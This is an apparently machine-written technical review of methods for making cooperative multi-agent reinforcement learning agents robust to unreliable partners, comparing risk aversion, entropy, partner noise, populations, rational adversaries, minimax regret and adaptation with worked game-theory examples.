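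Qu and colleagues also varied the entropy weight, ε. Enough entropy ends free-riding in their volunteer game, although they report that entropy alone does not end it and can't guarantee good results with new partners. If one risk-neutral agent volunteers slightly more often, the other volunteers less often, and the second change is p(1 − p)/ε times the size of the first, where p is the second agent's volunteering rate. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the second change is smaller than the first whenever ε exceeds 0.25, and the only equilibrium left is symmetric. Qu and colleagues fixed ε at 0.2, just below this value. An entropy weight of 0.25 has the same effect on free-riding as raising τ from 0 to 0.83 did.

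The remaining symmetric equilibrium may still be bad. In a symmetric game with two actions and a high entropy weight, greedified risk-neutral agents choose the better action against a partner who plays both actions equally often. Risk-averse agents prepare for a less favorable mix of actions. The table gives each agent's return when two greedified agents of the same kind play together, with ε high enough to leave only one equilibrium. It includes a Stag Hunt in which a hare is worth 1 instead of 2, and the volunteer game with two costs of volunteering.

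| Game | Risk-neutral agents | Cautious agents (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, hare worth 1 | both hunt stag: 4 | both hunt hare: 1 |
| Volunteer game, cost 0.4 | both volunteer: 0.6 | both volunteer: 0.6 |
| Volunteer game, cost 0.6 | neither volunteers: 0 | both volunteer: 0.4 |

In the middle row, both methods remove free-riding, so an experimenter couldn't tell whether caution had contributed anything. The methods give different results in the other rows. Caution ruins cooperation when the joint task needs both agents, but it gets the work done when a single agent can do it and the private cost is high. Greedification causes the complete failure in the last row. Risk-neutral agents that instead stay random at ε = 0.25 volunteer 45% of the time and earn 0.43 each.

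Randomness also makes policies less sensitive to small changes in estimated payoffs, a benefit that greedification can destroy. Gonzales and colleagues prove that an RQE changes only gradually as these estimates change, whereas a Nash equilibrium can change abruptly. In their example, two agents estimate the value of the second action at 0.99 and 1.01. Quantal agents with ε = 1 would choose the first action 50.3% and 49.7% of the time, so their policies would be nearly identical. After greedification, one always chooses the first action and the other always chooses the second, so they score nothing.

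A risk-averse quantal agent thus differs from a Nash agent in two ways, and either could make it more robust. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, an experiment has to compare this agent with a risk-neutral quantal agent at the same entropy weight. SRPO and IPPO did share an entropy weight in each experiment, but that isn't enough if IPPO would have done much better at a different weight.

This is a real possibility in Hanabi. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the same reduced version of the game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and found that self-play agents from different runs did much better together when trained with an entropy weight of 0.05 than with 0.01. Qu and colleagues trained their agents with a weight of 0.001.

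High-entropy agents may succeed with each other because all training runs produce the same policy. Lauffer and colleagues tested this in Overcooked by pairing agents trained with different methods. In the forced coordination kitchen, where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, high-entropy self-play agents worked well with each other but failed completely with low-entropy ones. In such a kitchen, a high cross-play score within one method is weak evidence of how well an agent would cope with a person.

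### Noise in the training partner

Entropy makes both agents random. A designer can instead add noise only to the partner, for example by making it act randomly in a fraction δ of its decisions during training. The agent then learns the best reply to an unreliable partner without having to act randomly itself.

Training with a partner who deviates is the most direct way to reduce the best-response gap. If training succeeds, the agent gets the highest possible average return with a partner who deviates in that way and at that rate, so a risk-averse policy can at most equal it. Caution can only help if the partner deviates more often than in training, or in a more harmful way. Suppose an agent trains with a stag hunter who switches to hare 30% of the time. It learns to hunt stag and earns 2.8 on average, and no policy does better. If the partner later switches 60% of the time, the agent earns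 1.6, while a hare hunter would earn 2.

Unlike the imagined adversary, random noise does not favour harmful actions. If a partner hunts stag with probability 90%, adding random actions at a rate of 0.2 lowers that probability to 82%. Even completely random actions lower it only to 50%, so an agent trained with random noise will never abandon the stag for a hare worth less than 2. The adversary lowers the probability to 14% at τ = 1.

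The timing of the noise matters as much as its amount. In the kitchen of Qu and colleagues, the idle cook's partner needs ten decisions to bring an onion. If the partner pauses independently in 30% of its decisions, the trip takes about 14. The onion still arrives, so the idle cook has little reason to help. If the partner instead stands still for 30% of whole rounds, no onion arrives in those rounds unless the idle cook fetches it. The average deviation rate is 0.3 in both cases, but the idle cook learns to take over only when the absences are long.

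Noise also brings the agent into unfamiliar positions. Practice from such positions raised scores with new partners in one of Gessler and colleagues' Overcooked kitchens, without any risk aversion. An adversary that moves differently from the usual partner gives the agent some of the same practice, which may explain part of SRPO's improvement in games like Overcooked.

### Populations of partners

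Population methods give partners consistent habits, which independent noise doesn't. They first train a set of different partners, then draw one for each round in which the agent learns. These methods far outscored self-play in Wang and colleagues' football scenario.

An agent trained this way usually maximizes its average return over the population, so the mix of partners determines what it learns. In the volunteer game with a cost of 0.4, an agent that meets each partner once should volunteer if half the population volunteers and free-ride if 70% does. If the designer includes too many partners who volunteer, the agent will learn to free-ride. A risk-averse agent partly corrects for this by giving extra weight to the partners who don't volunteer.

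If partners behave consistently, the agent can also learn to recognize which type it is playing with. Suppose it plays the volunteer game ten times with the same partner, who either always or never volunteers, and both types are equally common. An agent that always volunteers earns 6. One that volunteers in the first round and then does the opposite of what its partner did earns 9.6 with a volunteer and 6 with a free-rider, or 7.8 on average. It also avoids wasted work, since two volunteers together earn 1.2 per round, while a volunteer and a free-rider together earn 1.6. A very cautious agent would keep volunteering because it imagines a partner who could stop volunteering at any moment.

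Population methods take a lot of compute. Qu and colleagues also argue that good populations are hard to build and that their design usually relies on task-specific rules of thumb.

### Why adversaries learn sabotage

*Adversarial diversity* is an automatic way to build a population. It trains pairs of agents to score well with their own partner and badly with members of other pairs, on the assumption that low scores between pairs indicate different strategies. Lauffer and colleagues show with a small game how this goes wrong. One player chooses A or B, the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

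| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two useful strategies are A with C and B with E. The pairs score 2 in total with their own partners and 0 when they swap members. If the first pair replaces C with D, its own score drops by 0.1, but the total score between pairs drops by 1, because B now meets D. If a method subtracts λ times the between-pair score, this change raises its objective by λ − 0.1, so it selects D whenever λ is above 0.1. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so the pair has learned to lower scores with strangers without finding another useful strategy.

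Trained agents also sabotage strangers. In the Overcooked kitchen called cramped room, agents trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with the other pair, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when a stranger was cooking. CoMeDi is designed to prevent this by keeping agents from knowing whether their partner is a stranger, but it scored 220 and 2. Its approach can't help in the small game, where the players make a single decision without seeing anything.

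An adversary that only minimizes an agent's return can sabotage a shared-reward game even more directly, since it can always refuse to work. If all of the agent's actions then score equally badly, the agent learns nothing from the experience. SRPO limits this problem by penalizing its adversary for deviating from the real partner's behaviour.

### Adversaries that must be rational

Lauffer and colleagues propose instead restricting the adversary to policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D in the small game but allows an adversary that follows an unfamiliar convention, since that convention works with some partner.

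Their training method, *rational policy gradient* (RPG), enforces this with a further agent, the *manipulator*:

1. In a separate copy of the game, the adversary plays with the manipulator and learns only to get a high return there.
2. The adversary then plays the real game with the agent under test.
3. The manipulator adjusts its own behaviour so that what the adversary learns from it will lower the agent's return in the real game.
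4. The agent learns to do better with the adversary.

The manipulator has to calculate how changing its behaviour alters the adversary's next learning step. Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to attack a fixed self-play agent that scored 240 with its own partner in the cramped room. The agent's policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other. The manipulator taught the adversary to go counterclockwise, and the two cooks blocked each other and scored 4.6. Unlike a blocked plate dispenser, this is a problem the agent could learn to handle.

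The rationality condition has a gap, however, because a best response only has to perform well in situations that occur with the partner it responds to. For example, a cook that works normally if its partner first turns left, and blocks the dispenser otherwise, is still a best response to a partner that always turns left. RPG makes such behavior less likely by adding some cooperative practice with the agents that the adversary will meet in the real game. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the policies RPG finds in practice are rational.

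When the researchers combined RPG with adversarial diversity, the sabotage in the cramped room disappeared, and agents scored 240 with both pairs. This kitchen needs little coordination, so the result is better evidence that the agents were willing to cooperate than that they could adapt. In forced coordination, which is a better test, the RPG agents did almost perfectly with partners from every method, including self-play agents that couldn't work with each other. The researchers trained only five runs per method, but the differences were large.

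This robustness required much more computation. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trains twice as many agents, and adding RPG tripled that, to about six times as long as self-play. RPG also needs large batches of rounds because its estimates of how learning will change are noisy. Qu and colleagues report that SRPO took about as long as IPPO.

SRPO and RPG should also protect against different kinds of partners from each other. A Hanabi player who uses the opposite convention is perfectly rational but very far from the training partner in KL divergence, so RPG can prepare an agent for this player and SRPO mostly can't. When the reward is purely shared, a partner that freezes for a few seconds is not rational towards anyone whose work it delays, so RPG's adversary normally won't imitate it. That partner may still be close to the training partner in KL divergence,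 so SRPO's adversary can.

### Regret instead of return

Rational adversaries can still drive an agent to a safe action. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare is a best response to another hare hunter, so a rational adversary may do it. An agent trained for the best worst-case return will therefore hunt hare. Lauffer and colleagues found the same in Chicken, where each player loses 10 if neither gives way. The agent always gave way, with or without the rationality condition.

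*Minimax regret* training changes the adversary's goal to finding the partner with which the agent has the largest regret. An agent's regret with a partner is its best-response gap, the return it missed by not playing the best response to that partner. The agent tries to make its largest regret as small as possible.

The safe action can then also cause regret. If a joint stag hunt yields 4, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare is worth h, then hunting hare causes a regret of 4 − h when the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag causes a regret of h when the partner hunts hare. An agent that hunts stag with probability y has an average regret of (1 − y)(4 − h) with the first partner and yh with the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at y = 1 − h/4.

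| Value of a hare | Best worst-case return | Minimax regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | always hare | stag 97.5% of the time | 0.10 |
| 1 | always hare | stag 75% of the time | 0.75 |
| 2 | always hare | stag 50% of the time | 1.00 |
| 3 | always hare | stag 25% of the time | 0.75 |

An agent that maximizes its worst-case return chooses a certain 0.1 points over a possible 4. A minimax-regret agent instead decides how often to hunt based on what it could gain or lose. But at h = 2 it hunts only half the time and averages only 3 points with a perfectly reliable partner, so minimizing regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either.

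Rewarding the adversary for regret also removes its incentive to sabotage every policy equally. If a partner makes every policy score −1, the best policy also scores −1, so the agent's regret is zero. This works less well in practice because the best policy is unknown. One method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent with the same adversary and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. The adversary can then learn to help the second agent and sabotage the first.

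Lauffer and colleagues therefore added the rationality condition to PAIRED as well. They tested the trained agents in a game called STORM, in which two players walk around a grid and collect red or green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both players score 1 if the colours match. In this version the players couldn't see each other, so they had no chance to adapt. The researchers then fixed each agent's policy and trained two kinds of rational adversary against it, one to lower its return and one to raise its regret:

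| Training | Score at the end of training | Adversary lowers return | Adversary raises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case return with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Training on regret gave the highest score in the harshest test. Self-play agents scored 0.96 against the other adversary only because that attack often missed a weakness that the regret-raising attack exposed. The scores at the end of training were measured with different partners, which were adversaries in the last two rows, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.93 doesn't show how much score is lost by training for robustness.

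Adversarial diversity with RPG, which adapted well in Overcooked, did little better than self-play here. Its agents seem to rely on watching their partner, which this version of the game prevents. A risk-averse agent can be cautious without seeing its partner, so games with poor visibility would be good for comparing risk aversion with regret training.

### A fair comparison

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO only with IPPO, and Lauffer and colleagues compared RPG with self-play and other adversarial methods. Both groups used the reduced Hanabi, but their entropy weights differed by a factor of at least ten, and the SRPO paper concentrates on four players while the RPG paper uses two, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods.

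A direct comparison would need to train all these methods on the same tasks, with equal computing time, and test them with the same deviation rates and the same unfamiliar partners. Equal computing time matters because one run of adversarial diversity with RPG takes as long as about six runs of self-play, enough to try six entropy weights.

Such a comparison would reveal more about risk aversion itself on some tasks than on others. When one agent can do the work and loses little of its own reward by doing it, entropy, long partner absences and caution should all produce agents that contribute. Caution should stand out when whoever does the work loses a lot of reward, and do worst when a safe option with a modest reward competes with a task that needs both agents.

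## What robustness costs in peak performance, and how to set the degree of risk aversion

With any method for making an agent robust, the designer has to decide how much return with the trained partner to give up for robustness. To compare the options, the designer can plot each policy as a point, with its return with the trained partner, J(0), on the horizontal axis and its return with the perturbed partner, J(δ), on the vertical axis. A policy is worth considering only if no other policy is at least as good on both returns and better on one. The policies that meet this condition form the *frontier*.

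In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 2 and 0, a stag hunter earns 4 with the original partner and 4(1 − δ) with the perturbed partner, who fails to hunt stag with probability δ. A hare hunter earns 2 with either. At δ = 0.3 the stag hunter earns 2.8 with the perturbed partner, so it beats the hare hunter with both partners, and the hare policy is off the frontier even though it retains its full payoff. At δ = 0.6 the stag hunter earns only 1.6 with the perturbed partner, and both policies are on the frontier. In this game, peak performance and robustness therefore trade off only when δ is above 0.5.

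### When robustness costs something

With a fixed training partner, the best response to that partner has the highest possible J(0). An agent that has found it cannot raise J(0) by acting differently in situations this partner produces, and may lower it. But the agent's policy also covers situations the partner never produces, and improving its behavior there does not lower J(0). For example, a cook can learn what to do when the other cook stands still without changing what it does while the other cook works. In long tasks, an agent should therefore be able to gain some robustness with almost no loss in J(0), though this takes extra training.

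Caution can raise J(0) if the agent had not found the best response, as may have happened with the idle cooks of Qu and colleagues. It can also raise J(0) if the partner changes too, as with the two robots that push a load. Moderate caution in both robots (κ = 0.5) improves performance with both the usual partner and an idle one, so the risk-neutral pair is not on the frontier. More caution (κ = 0.8) improves performance further with an idle partner but loses some of the gain with the usual one, so it is better than κ = 0.5 only if the partner is idle in more than about 48% of rounds.

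Caution offers no such gain to a pair that has already reached the best joint outcome. When Gonzales and colleagues trained agents on the Stag Hunt, the most cautious ones earned only about a third of the team return of the least cautious. In the same paper's Overcooked experiments, moderate caution lowered performance only slightly, as SRPO did in Tag.

Gonzales and colleagues also claim that their theory shows a tradeoff between expected performance and robustness. The theory bounds the *regret* of their learning algorithm, which is how much an agent could still gain by changing its policy. The bound's main term is proportional to 1 + ε log n, where ε is the entropy weight and n is the number of actions. With five actions, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 raises this factor from 1.16 to 2.61, while the policy becomes less sensitive to errors in the estimated payoffs. But both results are upper bounds,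 so they don't rule out a policy that both performs well and is robust. Regret is also measured by the agents' own cautious valuation, which makes it a poor measure of the return they give up. Two hare hunters in equilibrium, for example, have no regret.

### The trade-off for a single agent

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the frontier for one agent whose model of its task may be wrong. A *Markov decision process* is a task in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action, apart from chance. Let P be a policy's expected return if the model is right, and R its expected return under the worst model in a stated set. The agent maximizes

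λP + (1 − λ)R,

where λ runs from 0 (only the worst case counts) to 1 (only the model counts). If only the rewards are uncertain, the solutions for all values of λ trace the whole frontier, and an efficient algorithm finds them in one pass.

In one of Xu and Mannor's examples, an agent decides when to replace a machine whose running cost rises and becomes less certain as it wears out. The policy with the lowest expected cost has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy at the other end of the frontier has an expected cost of 18.76, about 12% higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, about 12% lower. Xu and Mannor recommend looking at the entire frontier before choosing a point on it, instead of guessing a value of λ.

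The method carries over to the one-shot Stag Hunt, where a partner's deviation changes only the payoff. In longer tasks a deviation also changes what happens next, and the best policy may need to remember the past. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an agent can reach the same situation by two routes. It must choose between a certain reward of 5 and a risky option that yields 8 if the model is right and 4 in the worst case. With λ = 1/2, the risky option is better after the first route, since 8 + 4 exceeds 5 + 5. The second route occurs only if the model has already failed, so only the worst case counts and the agent should take the 5. Likewise, a cook who finds the plates missing should draw different conclusions depending on whether plates sometimes run out or only a misbehaving partner could have taken them.

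The set of models needs a cap on the deviation rate, because a partner who can block everything makes R the same for every policy. The theory also leaves out partners who learn, so it excludes gains like those of the two robots.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) develops a related idea for poker. A player has a model of an opponent but doesn't fully trust it, perhaps because the opponent's programmer has since made changes. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever serves the opponent best. The best policy under this assumption, called a *restricted Nash response*, is an ordinary equilibrium policy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the same construction as a game that opens with a chance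 move only the opponent sees.

In poker one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent uses the free part of its play to minimize the player's return. The player therefore maximizes p times its return against the model plus 1 − p times its worst-case return, which is Xu and Mannor's formula with p in place of λ. The restricted Nash response has the highest such weighted sum, so no policy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss can do better against the model.

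Johanson and colleagues tested this in two-player Texas Hold'em. The table shows three programs' average winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Two of the programs were built to beat an opponent called PsOpti4.

| Program | Against PsOpti4 | Average against seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |
| Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| Best response | 137 | −167 |

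The near-equilibrium program, the restricted Nash response and the best response are all on the frontier. Switching from the near-equilibrium program to the restricted Nash response gains 49 against PsOpti4 and loses 22 against the other opponents. Switching from there to the best response gains another 52 against PsOpti4 but loses another 204 against the others. The right choice depends on how often PsOpti4 is the opponent. The near-equilibrium program is best if PsOpti4 plays fewer than 31% of the matches, the best response if it plays more than 80%, and the restricted Nash response in between.

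The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to cooperation, because a partner who is free to choose isn't hostile. Suppose the modeled partner reliably hunts stag. If the agent hunts stag, a self-interested partner does too, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium at every p, and the agent has no protection against deviations. A designer can restore the protection by treating the free part of the partner's play as hostile. The agent then hunts stag if 4p is more than 2, and 1 − p acts as the deviation rate.

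How much protection a small sacrifice gives also varies. In *matching pennies*, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that the payoff this player misses when its belief about the other is right, and the most it can miss when the belief is wrong, always add up to 2. Since this concerns only one player's payoffs, it also holds for a cooperative game in which both players win 1 by matching and lose 1 otherwise. In that game, to reduce the most it can miss by one point when it misreads a convention, a player must give up one point when it reads the convention correctly.

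A good safe action improves the tradeoff between peak performance and robustness. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, following a presumed convention gives up nothing if the presumption is right and 4 points if it is wrong, while action 3 gives up 1 point in either case. Action 3 is therefore 1 point worse when the presumption is right and 3 points better when it is wrong.

### From a deviation rate to a choice

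An estimate of the deviation rate δ is often enough to choose between two policies. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, hunting stag earns the agent 4(1 − δ) and hunting hare earns it 2, so stag is better for the agent up to δ = 0.5. The better choice for the team depends on whether the designer controls both players or only one. If the designer controls both, a stag pair earns 8 − 6δ in total and a hare pair earns 4 − 2δ, because a deviating hare hunter goes after the stag alone and earns nothing. Stag is therefore better for every δ below 1. If the designer controls only one agent, and its partner is a stag hunter who deviates at rate δ, the team earns 8 − 6δ when the agent hunts stag and 2 + 2δ when it hunts hare, so stag is better for the team up to δ = 0.75.

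Now suppose that the stag takes k coordinated steps and that one slip by the partner ruins the hunt. Stag earns the agent 4(1 − δ)^k, so for a hare worth h the break-even rate is

δ* = 1 − (h/4)^(1/k).

| Value of a hare | One step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.129 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.003 |

At h = 2, a partner who is right on 93% of steps is not quite reliable enough for a ten-step stag hunt. If the hunters can repeat failed steps, errors only make the hunt longer. In that case, if an undisturbed stag hunt takes as long as a hare hunt, the partner reliability at which both give the same reward per unit of time is again 0.5.

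In a long task, the spread of δ among partners also matters. The next table compares three groups of partners, each of which deviates in 10% of decisions on average.

| Partners | Stag, one step | Stag, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| All deviate at 0.1 | 3.60 | 1.39 |
| Half never deviate, half deviate at 0.2 | 3.60 | 2.21 |
| Nine in ten never deviate, one in ten always does | 3.60 | 3.60 |

In the one-step game the return falls linearly as δ rises, so only the mean matters. In the ten-step game it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Further deviations by an already unreliable partner therefore reduce the return only slightly, and the same average deviation rate does less damage when the deviations are concentrated in a few partners. Hare always earns 2, so it is the better choice for the first group and the worse one for the other two. A log that pools all partners' decisions would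 show a rate of 0.1 in each case, so it couldn't be used to determine whether Hare is the better choice.

### Choosing τ

Since risk-neutral training is enough when the deviations are known exactly, τ only has to cover the part of the estimate that may be wrong. One way to set it is as follows:

1. Estimate how often partners deviate, how much the rate differs between them, and whether deviations come singly or in stretches.
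2. Train agents at τ = 0 and at values of τ that increase by a constant factor, with several runs for each.
3. Plot J(0) and J(δ) in raw points, for the agent and the team, and discard the settings that are off the frontier.
4. Choose among the rest by their average return with partners that played no part in training, weighted by how common each kind of partner is likely to be.

The first step can take more data than one would expect. Suppose a partner has made no mistakes so far and mistakes are independent. After 5 decisions, the designer can be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 0.5, the break-even rate for the one-step game. For ten steps, the break-even rate is 0.067, and the designer needs 44 decisions without a mistake to be equally confident that the partner's rate is below it.

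For the second step, the imagined adversary suggests where to start. It multiplies the odds of a harmful action by exp(τΔ), where Δ is the return that the action costs the agent. If the training partner deviates at rate δ₀ and the designer wants to prepare for δ₁, the matching value is

τ = (1/Δ) log( [δ₁/(1 − δ₁)] / [δ₀/(1 − δ₀)] ).

With δ₀ = 0.1, δ₁ = 0.3 and Δ = 4, this gives τ = 0.34. That is only a starting value, because in a real task some deviations do far more harm than others. The formula also fails if δ₀ is zero, since the KL adversary can't use actions that the partner never takes.

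If one failed partnership would do serious harm, the designer can set a minimum for J(δ) instead of using the average in the fourth step, then choose the setting with the highest J(0) among those that meet this minimum.

The fourth step needs new partners because a policy can be cautious only about the partners it has seen. It needs many of them because the highest of several scores is partly luck. If eight settings are equally good and each measured return has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. Testing the chosen setting once on another new set of partners gives an unbiased estimate of its return.

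### Fixed caution or adaptation

Even with a well-chosen τ, an agent treats reliable and unreliable partners alike. In the ten-step hunt where half the partners never deviate and half deviate at a rate of 0.2, an agent that always hunts stag earns 2.21. An agent that knew which partner it had would hunt stag with the first kind and hare with the second, and earn 3. If all partners deviate at a rate of 0.1, the agent gains nothing from knowing its partner's rate. Adaptation helps most when partners differ from each other and each is consistent.

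*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game that shows how large the difference can be. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob scores 1 for guessing the number, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for declining to guess, then learns the number. Suppose every Alice has a one-to-one code. A Bob who relies on his training partner's code scores 16 with that partner but averages −8 with strangers, because he guesses right only a quarter of the time. A Bob who always declines scores 0 with everyone. A Bob who declines until he has learned the code does so about three times and scores about 13 with a stranger.

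Ni and colleagues sort training partners into groups that work well together, train a specialist for each group, and choose a specialist by inferring the new partner's intentions. Their method did about as well as a single policy trained on all partners when there were few partners, and better as the number grew. The single policy tended to settle on behaviour that was passable with everybody. The method also did better in Overcooked.

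Adaptation can fail in tasks with rigid roles. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared TALENTS, an adaptive Overcooked agent, with a policy trained on a population of partners. TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens and the other policy 195, but in forced coordination the scores were 28 and 70. TALENTS also earned higher team scores in a study with 119 human participants. It keeps a weight for each type of partner and lowers the weight of types that predict the partner's actions badly. At every step it also spreads a little weight equally across all types, so that none is ever ruled out. Without this sharing, the agent kept its initial estimate of the partner's type when partners were switched halfway through a game, and its reward dropped.

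An adaptive agent takes time to recognize that its partner has changed. *CooT* (2025) reports that one such agent needed 3.67 Overcooked games on average to recover after a sudden change of partner. Suppose that an agent like this earns nothing while it recovers and twice as much as a cautious agent afterwards. It then earns more in total only if each partner stays for more than about seven games. When one early mistake ruins the whole task, the agent recognizes the change too late to save that task, so it has to be cautious from the start.

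A memory of past play does not guarantee adaptation either. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two methods for training a sequence model so that it can later improve from its own record of play without further training. With unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2, these agents often scored below random baselines and hardly improved over time, even though each partner kept the same policy throughout. A fixed cautious policy avoids this kind of failure, but it can also prevent learning. If the signalling game revealed the number only after a guess, a Bob who always declined to guess would never find out that he could trust Alice.

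None of these studies compares adaptation with a risk-averse policy, but the poker experiments show that an agent can combine the two. Johanson and colleagues built two adaptive programs that each chose among four counter-strategies based on results so far. One used best responses and the other used restricted Nash responses. Against two opponents not used to build the strategies, the program with best responses did poorly, while the one with restricted Nash responses won more than the fixed near-equilibrium program.

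Adjusting the degree of caution has so far helped less. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tested an agent that relied more on its model of an opponent as it grew more confident in that model, with its worst-case loss capped at 0.15. Against 24 opponents it gained 0.209 on average, versus 0.193 for a fixed setting with nearly the same worst case. The best setting differed between opponents. Against one that deviated strongly, an agent could get 46% of the possible gain while risking 6% of the best response's worst-case loss, but against one that deviated mildly, it could gain almost nothing within the cap.
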